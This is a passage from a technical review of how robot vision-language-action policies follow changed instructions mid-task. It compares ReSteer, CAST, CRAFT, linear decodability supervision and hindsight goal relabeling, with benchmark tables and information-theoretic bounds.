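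Li and colleagues prove that the ordinary imitation loss can't reveal this problem. Their proof starts with any policy and, wherever the state identifies the task, replaces the policy's instruction with the one the state implies. The two instructions always match in those states in the training data, so the altered policy has exactly the same loss, yet it ignores every switch. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change this. Like the bound on training loss, the proof shows only that such a policy is possible.

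A robot's movements reveal different parts of its goal at different times. Reaching for a bowl shows which object the robot will pick up, but not where it will put it. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 switches to a different object at step 20, and one of 48 at step 60. When the new instruction kept the object and changed only its destination, the policy succeeded every time for switches up to step 40 and in 14 of 16 episodes for switches at step 60. It failed when the switch came at step 80, when it was already carrying the bowl to the old destination.

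Some switches may fail because the policy lacks the skill to carry them out. At step 60 the response had recovered to 0.45, yet no switch succeeded, perhaps because no demonstration shows how to reach the other bowl from there. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on LIBERO-Goal by placing the arm in a pose from which the new task's demonstrations grasp the object. For switches at step 30, OpenVLA-OFT's success rose from 5.1% to 95.0%. The policy clearly had the skill to do the new task from that pose, although the pose also reveals the task.

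### How ReSteer measures steerability

In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) define steerability as the ability to respond properly to a new instruction in any state. To test it, they start a policy on one task, then switch to the instruction for another task in the scene at a sampled moment in the first 100 steps. They make ten attempts for every combination of starting task, new task and moment, and the steerability score is the average success rate. LIBERO-Goal has 90 ordered pairs of tasks, so testing about 20 moments per pair takes roughly 18,000 episodes.

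OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.252, MolmoAct (another open-source VLA) 0.295 and π0.5 0.403. All three succeed in over 90% of LIBERO-Goal episodes when the instruction stays fixed.

The average depends heavily on when the switches happen and which tasks they involve. *DeRail* (2026), *Causeway*, and *Heed* (Yardımcı, 2026) also tested π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal.

| Source | Switches tested | Success on the new task |
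|---|---|---|
| *DeRail* | All 90 pairs, step 10 | 90.0% |
| *DeRail* | All 90 pairs, step 25 | 34.4% |
| *DeRail* | All 90 pairs, step 60 | 17.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 71 pairs with different objects, step 30 | 29.9% |
| Yardımcı | 12 pairs, at 40% or 70% of the first task's usual duration | 0.8% |

The problem also occurs outside LIBERO. In *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 learned five skills in one scene of a different simulator. It succeeded in 97.8% of episodes when the instruction stayed fixed and 35.5% when it changed partway through.

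Yardımcı also found that GR00T N1.7 completed only the old task in 61% of episodes, while π0.5 completed neither task in 70%. For π0.5, the new instruction often disrupted the old task without getting the robot to complete the new one.

#### The coverage ratio

The steerability coverage ratio describes how widely a policy can switch between two tasks, i and j. Let Sᵢ be the set of states from which the policy completes task i with at least some chosen probability α when given that task's instruction. A state in Sᵢ is steerable from i to j if the policy also completes j with probability at least α after a switch there. The ratio is

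coverage ratio = (number of states steerable in both directions) / (number of states in Sᵢ or Sⱼ).

If a policy can complete at least one of the tasks from 100 states and can switch either way in 20 of them, the ratio is 20%.

Chen and colleagues write that steerable states are often fewer than the states from which the policy can do both tasks, but under their definitions the two sets are identical for a policy that sees only the current observation, as π0.5 does in their experiments. Such a policy has no memory of the old instruction, so completing j after a switch is the same as completing j from the state where the switch occurred. The ratio therefore measures the overlap between Sᵢ and Sⱼ. Like the score, it doesn't show whether a policy ignores an instruction or lacks the skill to follow it.

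### Generating the missing switches

ReSteer adds switches to the training data in five steps:

1. **Find states where the instruction has little effect.** At each state along a task, the program samples the policy's actions under every instruction. It then uses these samples to estimate I(A;G|O) for the policy's own actions, which is zero if every instruction produces the same movements. States with low values are more likely to be selected.
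2. **Choose a state from another task at the same stage.** The stages are pre-grasp, transport and place. The program labels them using the gripper's opening, its distance from the object and the object's height, and picks the matching state that needs the shortest connecting path.
3. **Connect the two states.** The arm moves in a straight line from the first to the second, and the policy then carries out the new task. The program saves successful attempts with the new instruction.
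4. **Retrain** the policy on these episodes together with the original demonstrations.
5. **Let the policy practice.** It attempts more switches, and the researchers retrain it on its own successes.

The same state now appears with two goals that need different actions. If the two goals are equally common in that state, the goal entropy there is 1 bit instead of zero.

Changing the goal partway through an episode can still leave shortcuts. If the arm only ever moved from the cup to the drawer, its position on the path between them would reveal that the goal was the drawer, so the data need switches in both directions. The data also need enough episodes without a switch, because if nearly every arm that came close to the cup then turned away, a policy could learn to turn away without reading the goal. ReSteer mixes one part original demonstrations with three parts generated data.

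The search for low values in step 1 can also select states that need no help. When two tasks begin by grasping the same bowl, the right movement is the same for both, and the policy may already switch perfectly, as π0.5 did when only the destination changed. Chen and colleagues prove that states with very low values can't be steerable, but they assume that a successful switch must change the action immediately. A state with a high value may not be steerable either, since a policy can respond to each instruction with a different wrong movement, as they acknowledge. Even so, the estimate correlated with the steerability score at 0.74 across models and above 0.9 among versions of π0.5.

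### What the added switches achieved

On LIBERO-Goal, ReSteer raised π0.5's score by about 11 points, to roughly 0.51, so nearly half of the switches still failed. The gain ranged from 5.1 points when the robot started by putting the bowl on the cabinet to 14.3 when it started by turning on the stove.

The generated connections alone added 8.8 points, and practice on successful switches provided the rest of the gain. A variant modelled on CAST, which adds short branches towards other goals to recordings, used only the opening of each connecting motion and improved the score less than ReSteer did. Choosing states with low values gave steadier gains than choosing states at random, but on a real robot the two methods were only five points apart (80% against 75%).

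In another run, the researchers generated data for only 20 of the 90 ordered switches. Success rose by 3.9 points on those and by 3.7 on the others. This suggests that a policy can learn something general about switching, although practice with unusual arm positions could also explain the gains. Such practice could also explain the results on three LIBERO-Object tasks, where ReSteer raised switching success from 25.8% to 44.1% but also raised ordinary success from 90.3% to 97.2%.

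*DeRail* independently tests ReSteer's public code, using 148 generated connections. Success rose from 52.2% to 62.2% when the goal switched at step 20, but fell from 28.9% to 26.7% when it switched at step 40. After practice on 154 successful switches, success reached 31.1% at step 40 and 30.0% at step 60, compared with 17.8% for the original policy at step 60. The percentages are consistent with 90 episodes each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

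#### In a real kitchen

Chen and colleagues also tested four tasks in a real kitchen scene: closing an oven, storing a tea bag in a drawer, and putting a bowl on a shelf or in a sink. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations raised π0.5's single-task success from 21% to 90%, but its switching success only from 7% to 33%. With ReSteer, switching success reached 73%, while single-task success fell to 85%. However, the paper's results for five individual switches average 40% with ordinary fine-tuning and 93% with ReSteer, so the exact gain is uncertain, though switching success more than doubled in both sets of figures.

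One of those switches went from closing the oven to putting the bowl on the shelf. The original π0.5 managed it every time, the fine-tuned version never did, and the ReSteer version did in 80% of trials. Fine-tuning on separate demonstrations of each task may have taught the policy to stop responding to a change of goal. But the original model completed the shelf task in only 20% of trials when given that task alone, so its perfect switching score may have been luck.

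#### A larger gain on one pair of tasks

The two-bowl experiment gives stronger evidence that the training data cause the problem. Li and colleagues built a scripted teacher that has access to the objects' positions. At a switch, it moves the arm above the new bowl, and π0.5 finishes the task. They then trained the policy by ordinary imitation on 596 of these episodes, 119 of them without a switch, and kept the network design and type of loss the same. Success on switches made after the policy had committed to a bowl rose from 1.2% to 87.5%. However, they trained and tested on the same pair of tasks, which is much easier than learning 90 kinds of switch at once.

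#### Learning from the policy's own successes

A policy's own successes come mostly from switches it could already make. *DeRail* compared retraining on these successes with retraining on successes from a steered policy, whose actions the researchers pushed away from competing tasks. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, retraining π0.5 on 104 ordinary successes raised its switching success from 23.3% to 32.5%. Retraining on the same number of steered successes raised it to 57.1%, with the steering turned off during the test. The gap was much smaller on LIBERO-Goal, where switching success was 48.9% with ordinary successes and 52.2% with steered ones.

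### The cost of covering every switch

The number of ordered pairs of tasks is n(n − 1), so it grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. Ten tasks have 90 pairs and 100 tasks have 9,900. With 20 moments per pair and ten attempts per moment, a full test would grow from 18,000 episodes to nearly two million. The amount of data needed to cover every switch would grow in the same way. But only tasks that are feasible in the same scene need to be paired, so 100 tasks spread evenly over ten scenes have 900 pairs. ReSteer also doesn't need to cover every state. On LIBERO-Goal, its generated data were 64% of the size of the original dataset.

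The procedure's reliance on pick-and-place stages is harder to avoid. Wiping a table or turning a knob doesn't divide neatly into pre-grasp, transport and place. Even among pick-and-place tasks, matching stages works best when both tasks use the same object or the gripper is empty. A robot carrying a bottle can't move in a straight line to a state where it is carrying a bowl. It has to put the bottle down first, and the procedure has no step for that. Chen and colleagues leave safety checks to future work, such as checking whether a requested switch would drop an object onto something fragile.

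*SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) avoids both problems by teaching the robot to undo its current task. It pairs ordinary recordings with mismatched instructions and replaces the recorded actions. If the robot is touching an object, the new action reverses its recent movement. Otherwise, the arm returns to a standard starting pose, from which the robot can follow the usual demonstrations. No one has to record a separate motion for every pair of tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, the resulting policy succeeded in 93.5% of switches before contact, 50.9% during contact and 68.7% after the first task, compared with 40.7%, 8.3% and 10.2% for π0.

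Undoing a task needs much less goal information than redirecting it. The robot only has to detect whether the instruction still matches what it is doing, which takes at most one bit of information. It can choose among the new tasks once it is back at the start. SwitchVLA also receives the previous instruction as an input, so it can detect a change by comparing the two instructions, without relating either to the scene.

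Telling an agent to stop is also a change of goal, and the dataset may need examples of stopping partway through a task. *DeRail* fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then gave it that instruction partway through other tasks. The policy often failed to stop, and when its gripper was already close to an object, it tended to continue the grasp.

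## Counterfactual relabeling of instructions

LangGap's scripted demonstrations and ReSteer's planned transitions both need a robot or simulator that can return to the recorded scene, which is impossible for most published datasets. Counterfactual relabeling keeps the recorded images and adds new instructions. The same kitchen image could then appear in training once with "open the drawer" and again with "put the cup on top".

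Relabeling a recording is difficult because each new instruction needs its own correct action. If the robot opened the drawer in the recording, the dataset contains the right movement for the original instruction but none for the new one. Researchers have tried generating the missing movement, taking it from another demonstration, and training the network to find the new target without any movement data.

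### Why new words alone don't help

The cheapest change is to reword the original instruction, which keeps the recorded action correct. Let W be the wording of a goal G. Once the observation and the goal are known, the choice of words says nothing more about the action, so

I(A;W|O) ≤ I(A;G|O).

If a scene has one task with five equally common wordings, the entropy of the text is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, but the goal information is zero. A dataset can therefore have very varied language without requiring a policy to use it.

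Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, tested reworded instructions and new tasks separately. A vision-language model cut 570 LIBERO demonstrations into subtasks and wrote several wordings for each. The varied wordings raised the success rate of Octo, a small open-source policy, from 76% to 91% on familiar single-goal tasks with new wording. On familiar instructions in scenes where nobody had demonstrated them, Octo's success rate fell from 27% to about 22%, while that of π0-FAST, a version of π0, rose from 31% to 34%. The standard errors are mostly 10 points or more, so neither of these small changes is strong evidence of an effect.

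Pairing a different instruction with the old action is worse than rewording the instruction. Suppose half the copies of the drawer recording now have the instruction "put the cup on top", but the arm still opens the drawer. The instruction has an entropy of 1 bit, but the action doesn't vary with it. Before this change, the training loss didn't depend on how the policy would respond to the cup instruction. Now a policy that responds by moving towards the cup has a higher loss than one that ignores the instruction.

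Wrong pairs also damage scenes that had useful goal information. If two equally common goals need different moves, and a share ε of the demonstrations have the other goal's instruction, the goal information is

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

Swapping 30% of the labels reduces the information an instruction carries about the demonstrated task from 1 bit to 0.12 bits. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels on 30% of LIBERO demonstrations, then searched for the errors before training a policy. Finding them helped most where the policy needed language to identify the task.

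The old action stays correct when the new instruction changes only a later part of the task. For example, an arm reaching for a blue cube should keep reaching whether the cube goes on the blue plate or the red one.

### CAST: generating the missing movement

CAST, the method that Glossop and colleagues developed, generates a short new movement for each new instruction. They first applied it to recordings of wheeled robots driving through buildings and outdoor areas, which had no instructions at all:

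1. **Cut the recordings into atomic movements.** A program splits each recording wherever the robot's heading changes sharply. It labels each piece with one of six commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.
2. **Describe the recorded behavior.** A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes instructions that match what the robot actually did.
3. **Propose alternatives.** The boundaries between pieces serve as decision points. For each one, the model proposes an instruction that the robot could have followed instead, together with the matching command. Where the robot turned right into a hallway, it might propose going to a door on the left, with the command "turn left".
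4. **Generate the movement.** A small atomic policy, trained on the pieces from step 1, takes the image and the new command and produces the next eight steps.
5. **Append the result.** The recording up to the decision point, followed by the new movement, becomes another training example with the new instruction.

The atomic policy can follow its commands because the program computed them from the movements. "Turn left" predicts the movement in almost any hallway, though the policy still needs the image to avoid walls.

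The final navigation dataset had 16,000 recordings, 65,000 descriptions of recorded behavior and 86,000 counterfactual movements. For robot arms, Glossop and colleagues used 60,000 recordings from BridgeData V2 and generated 500,000 counterfactual instructions and actions. If the recorded task was "put the corn in the pot" and there was also a plate on the table, the new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate". The actions came from an existing policy that follows short commands such as "move the corn to the plate".

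The competing examples share the same image, so the agent can't infer the goal from small differences between starting scenes. But the movements are the same for both instructions until the decision point, so the goal information is concentrated around that point. CAST doesn't generate images of what the robot would have seen afterwards.

#### The bound behind CAST

Let C be the atomic command that a program would compute from an action A. The goal can affect this command only by affecting the action, so for a given observation the dependence runs G → A → C. Processing the action into a command can't add information about the goal, which gives

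I(A;G|O) ≥ I(C;G|O).

Writing out the right-hand side as a difference of entropies gives the bound:

I(A;G|O) ≥ H(C|O) − H(C|G,O).

H(C|O) is high when the same image appears with many different commands, and H(C|G,O) is low when each instruction makes the command clear. If left, right and straight ahead are equally common at a junction and each instruction fixes the command, the goal information is at least log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If every instruction is as vague as "explore the building", the two entropies are equal and the bound is zero.

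For generated movements, the command instead comes first, and the atomic policy then produces the action. The bound still holds for the command computed from the finished movement, but it holds for the command the vision-language model issued only if that command can be recovered from the movement.

Glossop and colleagues concede that the precise relationship between CAST and these quantities is heuristic. They also assume without proof that raising the goal information makes a policy follow language better.

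The bound also can't detect wrong labels. If the labels swapped left and right throughout the dataset, every term would stay the same and the robot would learn to turn the wrong way. Eleven people therefore checked 220 of the counterfactual labels and judged about 70% correct. A label counted as correct only if the objects were there, the movement matched the description, and the movement made sense in the scene. Most incorrect labels failed the last criterion, including some with endings that would probably have caused a collision.

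#### Navigation tests

Glossop and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA, CounterfactualVLA, on the CAST data. They compared it with an otherwise identical "standard VLA" trained only on the recorded behavior and its descriptions. The tests used 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials each.

There were three other comparisons. In the first, a vision-language model chose commands for the atomic policy while the robot was driving. The second was CoNVOI, an earlier system that has a vision-language model choose a route on a numbered grid and uses a laser scanner to avoid obstacles. The third was a smaller network trained on the CAST data, combining a ResNet image network with a separate language encoder.

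| Kind of instruction | CounterfactualVLA | Standard VLA | Atomic policy with planner | CoNVOI | ResNet with CAST data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24/45 | 7/45 | 7/45 | 20/30 | 18/45 |
| Keep moving along something | 27/45 | 2/45 | 8/45 | 6/30 | 8/45 |
| Move relative to something | 17/45 | 14/45 | 11/45 | 14/45 | 18/45 |
| All | 68/135 (50%) | 23/135 (17%) | 26/135 (19%) | 40/105 (38%) | 44/135 (33%) |

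These totals are sums of the paper's results for individual instructions. By this count, CounterfactualVLA is 33 points ahead of the standard VLA, while the paper's headline figure is 27 points. The gain is large either way. On the 21 instructions that CoNVOI also attempted, CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 57 of 105 trials and CoNVOI in 40.

The ResNet's score suggests the data matter a great deal. With CAST data, this smaller network succeeded about twice as often as the standard VLA, which had a much stronger pretrained model but no counterfactual examples. The planner's low score shows that access to the atomic movements isn't enough. Glossop and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the planner choosing each command without knowing where it will lead.

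The results for instructions such as "move to the left of the chair" are less convincing. CounterfactualVLA did only slightly better than the standard VLA, and the ResNet did as well as either. The standard VLA passed a pillar on the requested side in all ten trials, five for each side, while CounterfactualVLA succeeded in two of the ten. A policy that ignored its instruction couldn't have chosen the correct side every time from the same starting position, so the standard VLA may have been using language here.

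When a person walked in front of the robot during six hallway tasks, CounterfactualVLA's success rate fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and from 63% to 43% at night. The robot often avoided the person but then failed to return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that slow inference or the lack of counterfactual images could be responsible.

#### Manipulation with distractors

On a real robot arm, each policy had ten trials on each of six tasks. Without distractors, CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the standard VLA in 32. With distractors, the results for individual tasks add up to 32 successes for CounterfactualVLA and 19 for the standard VLA, although the paper prints a total of 35 for CounterfactualVLA.

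Three of the tasks ask for the same mushroom in different places.

| Instruction, with distractors present | CounterfactualVLA | Standard VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Put the mushroom in the pot | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| Put the mushroom on the cloth | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| Put the mushroom on the plate | 4/10 | 8/10 |

The standard VLA's scores fit a policy that tends to move the mushroom to the plate whatever the instruction. If all three destinations were available every time, a policy that ignored the goal could succeed in at most a third of trials on average. The standard VLA succeeded in 8 of 30 and CounterfactualVLA in 14 of 30. But Glossop and colleagues describe the standard VLA as often wavering between possible actions, and they didn't report where the mushroom ended up in failed trials.

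### CRAFT: borrowing a movement from another demonstration

The missing movement often already appears in a demonstration of a different task. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions that combine familiar parts in new ways. It defines a skill as an operation together with its object or place, such as picking up the blue cube.

Policies that choose correctly among the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks can still fail when given a new instruction in the same scene. Yang and colleagues wrote five new instructions for the LIBERO-Goal scene, such as "put the wine bottle on the stove". The training data include picking up the bottle and putting a bowl on the stove, but never putting the bottle on the stove. π0.5 succeeded in 97.4% of trials on the original pick-and-place tasks and 50.9% on the new ones. GR00T N1.7 fell from 96.1% to 2.0%. In 38.4% of trials on the new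 tasks, π0.5 instead completed a demonstrated task with the same object, for example by putting the bottle on the rack.

The recorded action from another scene can't simply be copied, because the blue cube may be somewhere else. Yang and colleagues' method, CRAFT, makes the skill transferable without transferring the movement itself:

1. A vision-language model marks where each demonstration passes from one skill to the next.
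2. The network produces two internal summaries. The skill summary draws on the image and the instruction, and the state summary draws on the image alone. The action expert uses both to predict a movement.
3. Training swaps skill summaries between demonstrations. A summary from another demonstration of the same skill should still lead to the right movement, while one from a different skill should not.
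4. CRAFT then keeps an image and changes its instruction to a combination that nobody demonstrated. It finds another demonstration, r, of the skill now required, and combines the new skill summary with r's own state summary. The correct answer is the movement recorded in r.

The loss for this last step is

‖v(state summary of r, new skill summary) − recorded target of r‖²,

where v is the action expert's prediction. The action expert's weights stay fixed for this loss, so the network can reduce it only by producing a skill summary that leads to the right movement. Every target is a real action for the scene in which someone recorded it.

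If only a later part of the instruction changes, the old action remains correct and r is the original recording.

#### Results on new combinations

One simulated test has four cubes and four plates in matching colours. Yang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of the four same-colour pairs and tested the other 12 pairs. The goal entropy is 2 bits at the start, but once the arm has the blue cube, every demonstration continues to the blue plate, so the words that name the plate add no information. A second test adds a button to press, with two demonstrated combinations and six new ones.

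| Test | Training method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Fine-tuning the whole network | 8.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Pick and place | Best alternative | 66.5% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Pick and place | CRAFT | 84.2% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| Pick, place and press | Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Pick, place and press | Best alternative | 21.8% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
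| Pick, place and press | CRAFT | 62.6% | 40.7% | 31.9% |

The table shows success on new combinations; CRAFT's success on the demonstrated ones stayed between 94.0% and 99.7%. The strongest alternative for π0.5 was Fang and colleagues' guidance method, which amplifies the effect of the instruction at test time. They applied it to a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which had already reached 46.3% on pick and place without guidance. The fine-tuning method therefore makes a large difference on the same data.

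Yang and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its success on the new combinations and then reported scores from those same trials. This makes all the scores somewhat too high, including those of the alternatives, but is unlikely to explain gaps this large. They also trained each model only once per setting.

Removing parts of the method shows that CRAFT needs both kinds of counterfactual instruction. On pick and place, π0.5 reached 84.2% when trained with both, 14.7% with only changes to the current skill, and 0.4% with only changes to later skills. If every mixed-colour instruction calls for a change of movement, the policy may learn to turn away whenever the colours differ. Examples in which the robot should carry on would prevent this, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

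On a real arm, the researchers recorded 20 demonstrations for each same-colour pair. On new pairs, π0.5 succeeded in 43 of 60 trials with CRAFT and 9 of 60 with ordinary fine-tuning. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the demonstrated pairs.

CRAFT needs a fixed order of operations and at least one demonstration of every skill. It also assumes that later parts of the instruction don't affect the current movement. That is reasonable for cubes, but a person may grasp a bottle differently depending on whether it will stand on a shelf or lie in a rack. In such a task, CRAFT would train the policy to use the wrong grasp for the new destination.

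### Teaching the target without an action

*Beyond Linear Decodability* removes the need for a new action in world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict video. Jiang and colleagues had found that such policies retain the name of the requested object internally even while reaching for the usual object. If a policy can already grasp the requested object, it may only need a stronger signal about which object to choose.

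The researchers tested this idea before training anything. They ran the OpenWAM model on the same image with two instructions and isolated the part of its internal activity that changed with the requested object. They then multiplied that part by 32 and added it back at the object named in the instruction. On LIBERO-CF tasks that change which object to pick up, success rose from 3.8% to 53.0%.

Their training method, linear decodability supervision (LDS), strengthens this signal permanently. Each training image has a mask that marks the pixels belonging to the requested object or destination. Small linear classifiers use the network's internal activity to predict which parts of the image belong to the target. Their prediction error is also used to adjust the network, so it learns to mark the requested target more clearly. Most of the loss weight is on telling the target apart from the other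 candidates, and only 5% is on the background. The researchers discard the classifiers after training.

#### Two instructions, one set of recordings

To test LDS, the researchers built pairs of instructions that share the same starting scene, such as "grasp and lift the white shoe" and "grasp and lift the brown shoe". They used 25 scenes for picking objects up and 25 for placing them. In each scene, they gave three demonstrations to one instruction, chosen at random, and none to the other. LDS trained on target masks for both.

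| Model | Undemonstrated picking, before and after LDS | Undemonstrated placement, before and after | Demonstrated instructions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 6.0% → 71.2% | 9.2% → 37.6% | 99.0% → 97.6% |
| InternW0-Δ | 0.0% → 61.6% | 18.0% → 33.2% | 90.8% → 92.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 4.8% → 34.8% | 14.4% → 13.2% | 78.8% → 78.6% |

OpenWAM went from near-total failure on the undemonstrated picking instructions to success in most trials, without training on actions for any of them. It touched the right object in 99.6% of those trials, so most of its remaining failures were in the grasp or lift. Placement improved much less. LingBot-VA did slightly worse at placement because it lost some of its ability to grasp. The share of its placement trials with a valid grasp fell from 95.2% to 64.4%. The researchers suspect that this model shares so many parameters between video and action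 that changing one disrupts the other.

Since the masks covered both instructions in every test scene, these results don't show whether the skill carries over to new scenes. A separate test on LIBERO-CF withheld all masks from some scenes. InternW0-Δ succeeded in 67.7% of trials in those scenes, compared with 71.8% on the exact starting states for which it had masks. On LangGap the drop was larger, from 69.1% to 45.8%.

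In a real-robot test with three coloured buttons, every training recording showed the robot pressing the red one. When asked to press the green or blue one, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA failed in all ten trials, and InternW0-Δ succeeded in four. With LDS, all three models succeeded every time. The test favours LDS, which teaches only where to go, because pressing each button takes nearly the same movement.

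The same researchers also trained OpenWAM on full demonstrations of both instructions, which raised success in new scenes from 11% to 48%. That figure isn't comparable with the LDS results above, because the scenes were different and LDS had masks for its test scenes.

### Which errors each training signal can introduce

| Method | Where the signal for the new instruction comes from | What can go wrong |
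|---|---|---|
| CAST | A generated movement | The instruction doesn't fit the scene, or the movement doesn't fit the instruction |
| CRAFT | A real movement from another demonstration | The skill labels are wrong, or the movement depends on a later goal |
| LDS | A mask of the new target | The mask marks the wrong object, or the policy lacks the movement |

CAST covers the widest range of instructions because the vision-language model can propose anything the atomic policy can carry out. It also trains directly on its own mistakes, so an ending that drives through a bench becomes an example of correct behavior. CounterfactualVLA still avoided collisions well in practice.

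CRAFT's targets are real actions, so they are physically possible where the demonstrator performed them. The weak point is the match between skills, because if the vision-language model puts the boundary between picking and placing slightly too late, frames in which the arm is already carrying the cube are treated as examples of picking it up.

A mask can't teach a wrong movement directly, but it carries less information than an action. "Open the drawer" and "close the drawer" have the same target, so a mask of the drawer can't help a policy tell them apart. Masks for real images also take some manual work. In the researchers' puzzle recordings, 545 of 1,034 clips needed human review after automatic labelling, and reviewers rejected 23 because the system had missed an object.

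Checking generated actions is harder than checking masks. Holk and colleagues' audit compares the camera footage and arm movements of each recording with those of similar recordings, and flags instructions that don't match. CAST adds endings that nobody filmed, so a reviewer can judge them only from the images before the branch and the planned path.

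## Hindsight goal relabeling

Hindsight goal relabeling keeps the recorded actions and replaces the goal with something the agent achieved. If a robot tried to push a box to the edge of a table but left it in the middle, the recording becomes an example of pushing a box to the middle. The new goal is always feasible, and no one has to generate a movement. CAST and CRAFT, by contrast, start from an instruction that the robot didn't follow and have to find the right action for it.

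Researchers developed the method to help agents learn when rewards are rare. Whether it also makes an agent use its goal depends on what the recordings contain.

### Hindsight Experience Replay

The idea dates from 1993, but the best-known version comes from Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They studied sparse rewards, where the agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches the goal and 0 once it is there. An agent that never reaches the goal gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. The algorithm fixes this in five steps:

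1. Choose a goal g and a starting state, and run the current policy for one episode.
2. Store every step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience, together with g and the reward.
3. Choose one or more goals g′ that the episode achieved.
4. Store every step again with g′ in place of g, and recompute the reward as if g′ had been the goal all along.
5. Train on random batches from the buffer, then repeat.

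Replacing the goal is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not their effects. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. The designer also needs a rule for finding a goal that a given state satisfies. When the goal is a position for a box, the rule is to use the box's position in that state.

In one test, the agent flips one bit at a time in a row of bits until the row matches a target. Deep Q-learning, a standard value-learning method, solved this for up to 13 bits without relabeling, and for 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible states, with it. On a simulated robot arm, another standard method failed without relabeling at pushing a box, sliding a puck and lifting a box to a point in the air. With relabeling, it solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

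These gains don't show that relabeling makes a policy use its goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose the target position at random, independently of the box's position, so a goal-blind policy would rarely have succeeded with or without relabeling. Relabeling also helped when the target was the same in every episode and a goal-blind policy could have succeeded.

#### Choosing the new goal

The simplest choice of substitute goal, called "final", is what the agent had achieved at the end of the episode. For each step, the "future" choice picks k random states from later in the same episode. It worked best with k at 4 or 8, and it was the only choice that nearly solved the sliding task. At k = 4, four-fifths of the stored steps have a substitute goal. Results got worse above 8, which the researchers attribute to the shrinking share of steps that keep the original goal.

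#### Imitating relabeled episodes

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, removed the rewards. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), collects episodes with the current policy, relabels them with goals they reached, and trains the policy to imitate them. It maximises the average of

log π(aₜ | sₜ, g′),

where g′ is a state that the episode reached after step t. An agent can start with random movements and treat its own episodes as expert demonstrations of how to get wherever it ended up. Ghosh and colleagues reported that this beat value-based methods on several robotic tasks, though later comparisons have been less favourable.

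### When relabeling makes the goal matter

GCSL uses the ordinary imitation loss, so goal information again measures how much a policy can gain by using its goal. Relabeling changes the goals in a dataset but not the pairs of observations and actions. The uncertainty about the action given only the observation, H(A|O), therefore stays the same, and it sets a limit:

I(A;G|O) = H(A|O) − H(A|O,G) ≤ H(A|O).

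If the recordings contain only one action for a given observation, the right-hand side is zero, and no choice of labels can make the goal informative there.

Suppose every episode in a scene follows the same path, and 16 states still lie ahead. "Future" relabeling pairs the current state with 16 different goals, which gives a goal entropy of 4 bits. But the recorded action is the same for all 16, so the goal information is zero. A policy that always follows the path fits the data perfectly without using the goal.

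Suppose the path forks, and half of the episodes go each way. A goal beyond the fork reveals which branch the episode took, so it gives 1 bit of information about the action at the fork. One step later, the agent's position reveals the branch, so the goal again adds no information.

The table gives both quantities in bits. It assumes that no path visits a state twice and that "future" relabeling draws each later state equally often.

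| Recorded episodes from the current state | "Final": goal entropy | "Final": goal information | "Future": goal entropy | "Future": goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path with 16 states ahead | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Fork into two separate branches of 8 states | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Fork into two branches of 8 states, then 8 shared states | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| One step past the fork, on separate branches | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |

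When the branches rejoin, "future" relabeling has an advantage over relabeling with the final state, because half of the "future" goals lie on a single branch and so indicate which way to turn. The final state is the same for both branches and doesn't provide this information.

If a 20-step episode has one even fork, where episodes split equally between two branches, the goal adds 1 bit of information at that step and nothing at the other 19, an average of 0.05 bits per step. Adding more labels to each step doesn't raise this average, but recording more forks does, especially even ones.

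Varied actions aren't always enough to make a policy use distant goals. Suppose an arm wobbles left or right at random and then reaches the same cup. Using the cup as the goal label gives no information about which way the arm wobbled, whereas using the very next state shows the direction exactly. A policy could therefore learn to respond to goals one step away while ignoring distant ones.

### Writing the instruction afterwards

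People can also relabel a recording in words, by describing what the robot did. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, did this with play data, which is recorded while a person operates the robot without a list of tasks. Because people wrote the instructions after the recording, the instructions covered both specific actions and general movements that belonged to no task. The policy learned from both these instructions and goal images.

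During play, an operator can often take different actions from similar positions. For example, they might open a drawer, return to nearly the same position a minute later, and press a button. The two labels then indicate which action followed in each segment of the recording. But an operator who always opened the drawer first would record only one path, no matter how many sentences people later wrote about it.

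In Lynch and Sermanet's tests, 74.3% of the instructions also appear in the play data. The tests therefore measure how well the policy follows sentences it has seen more than how well it understands new ones.

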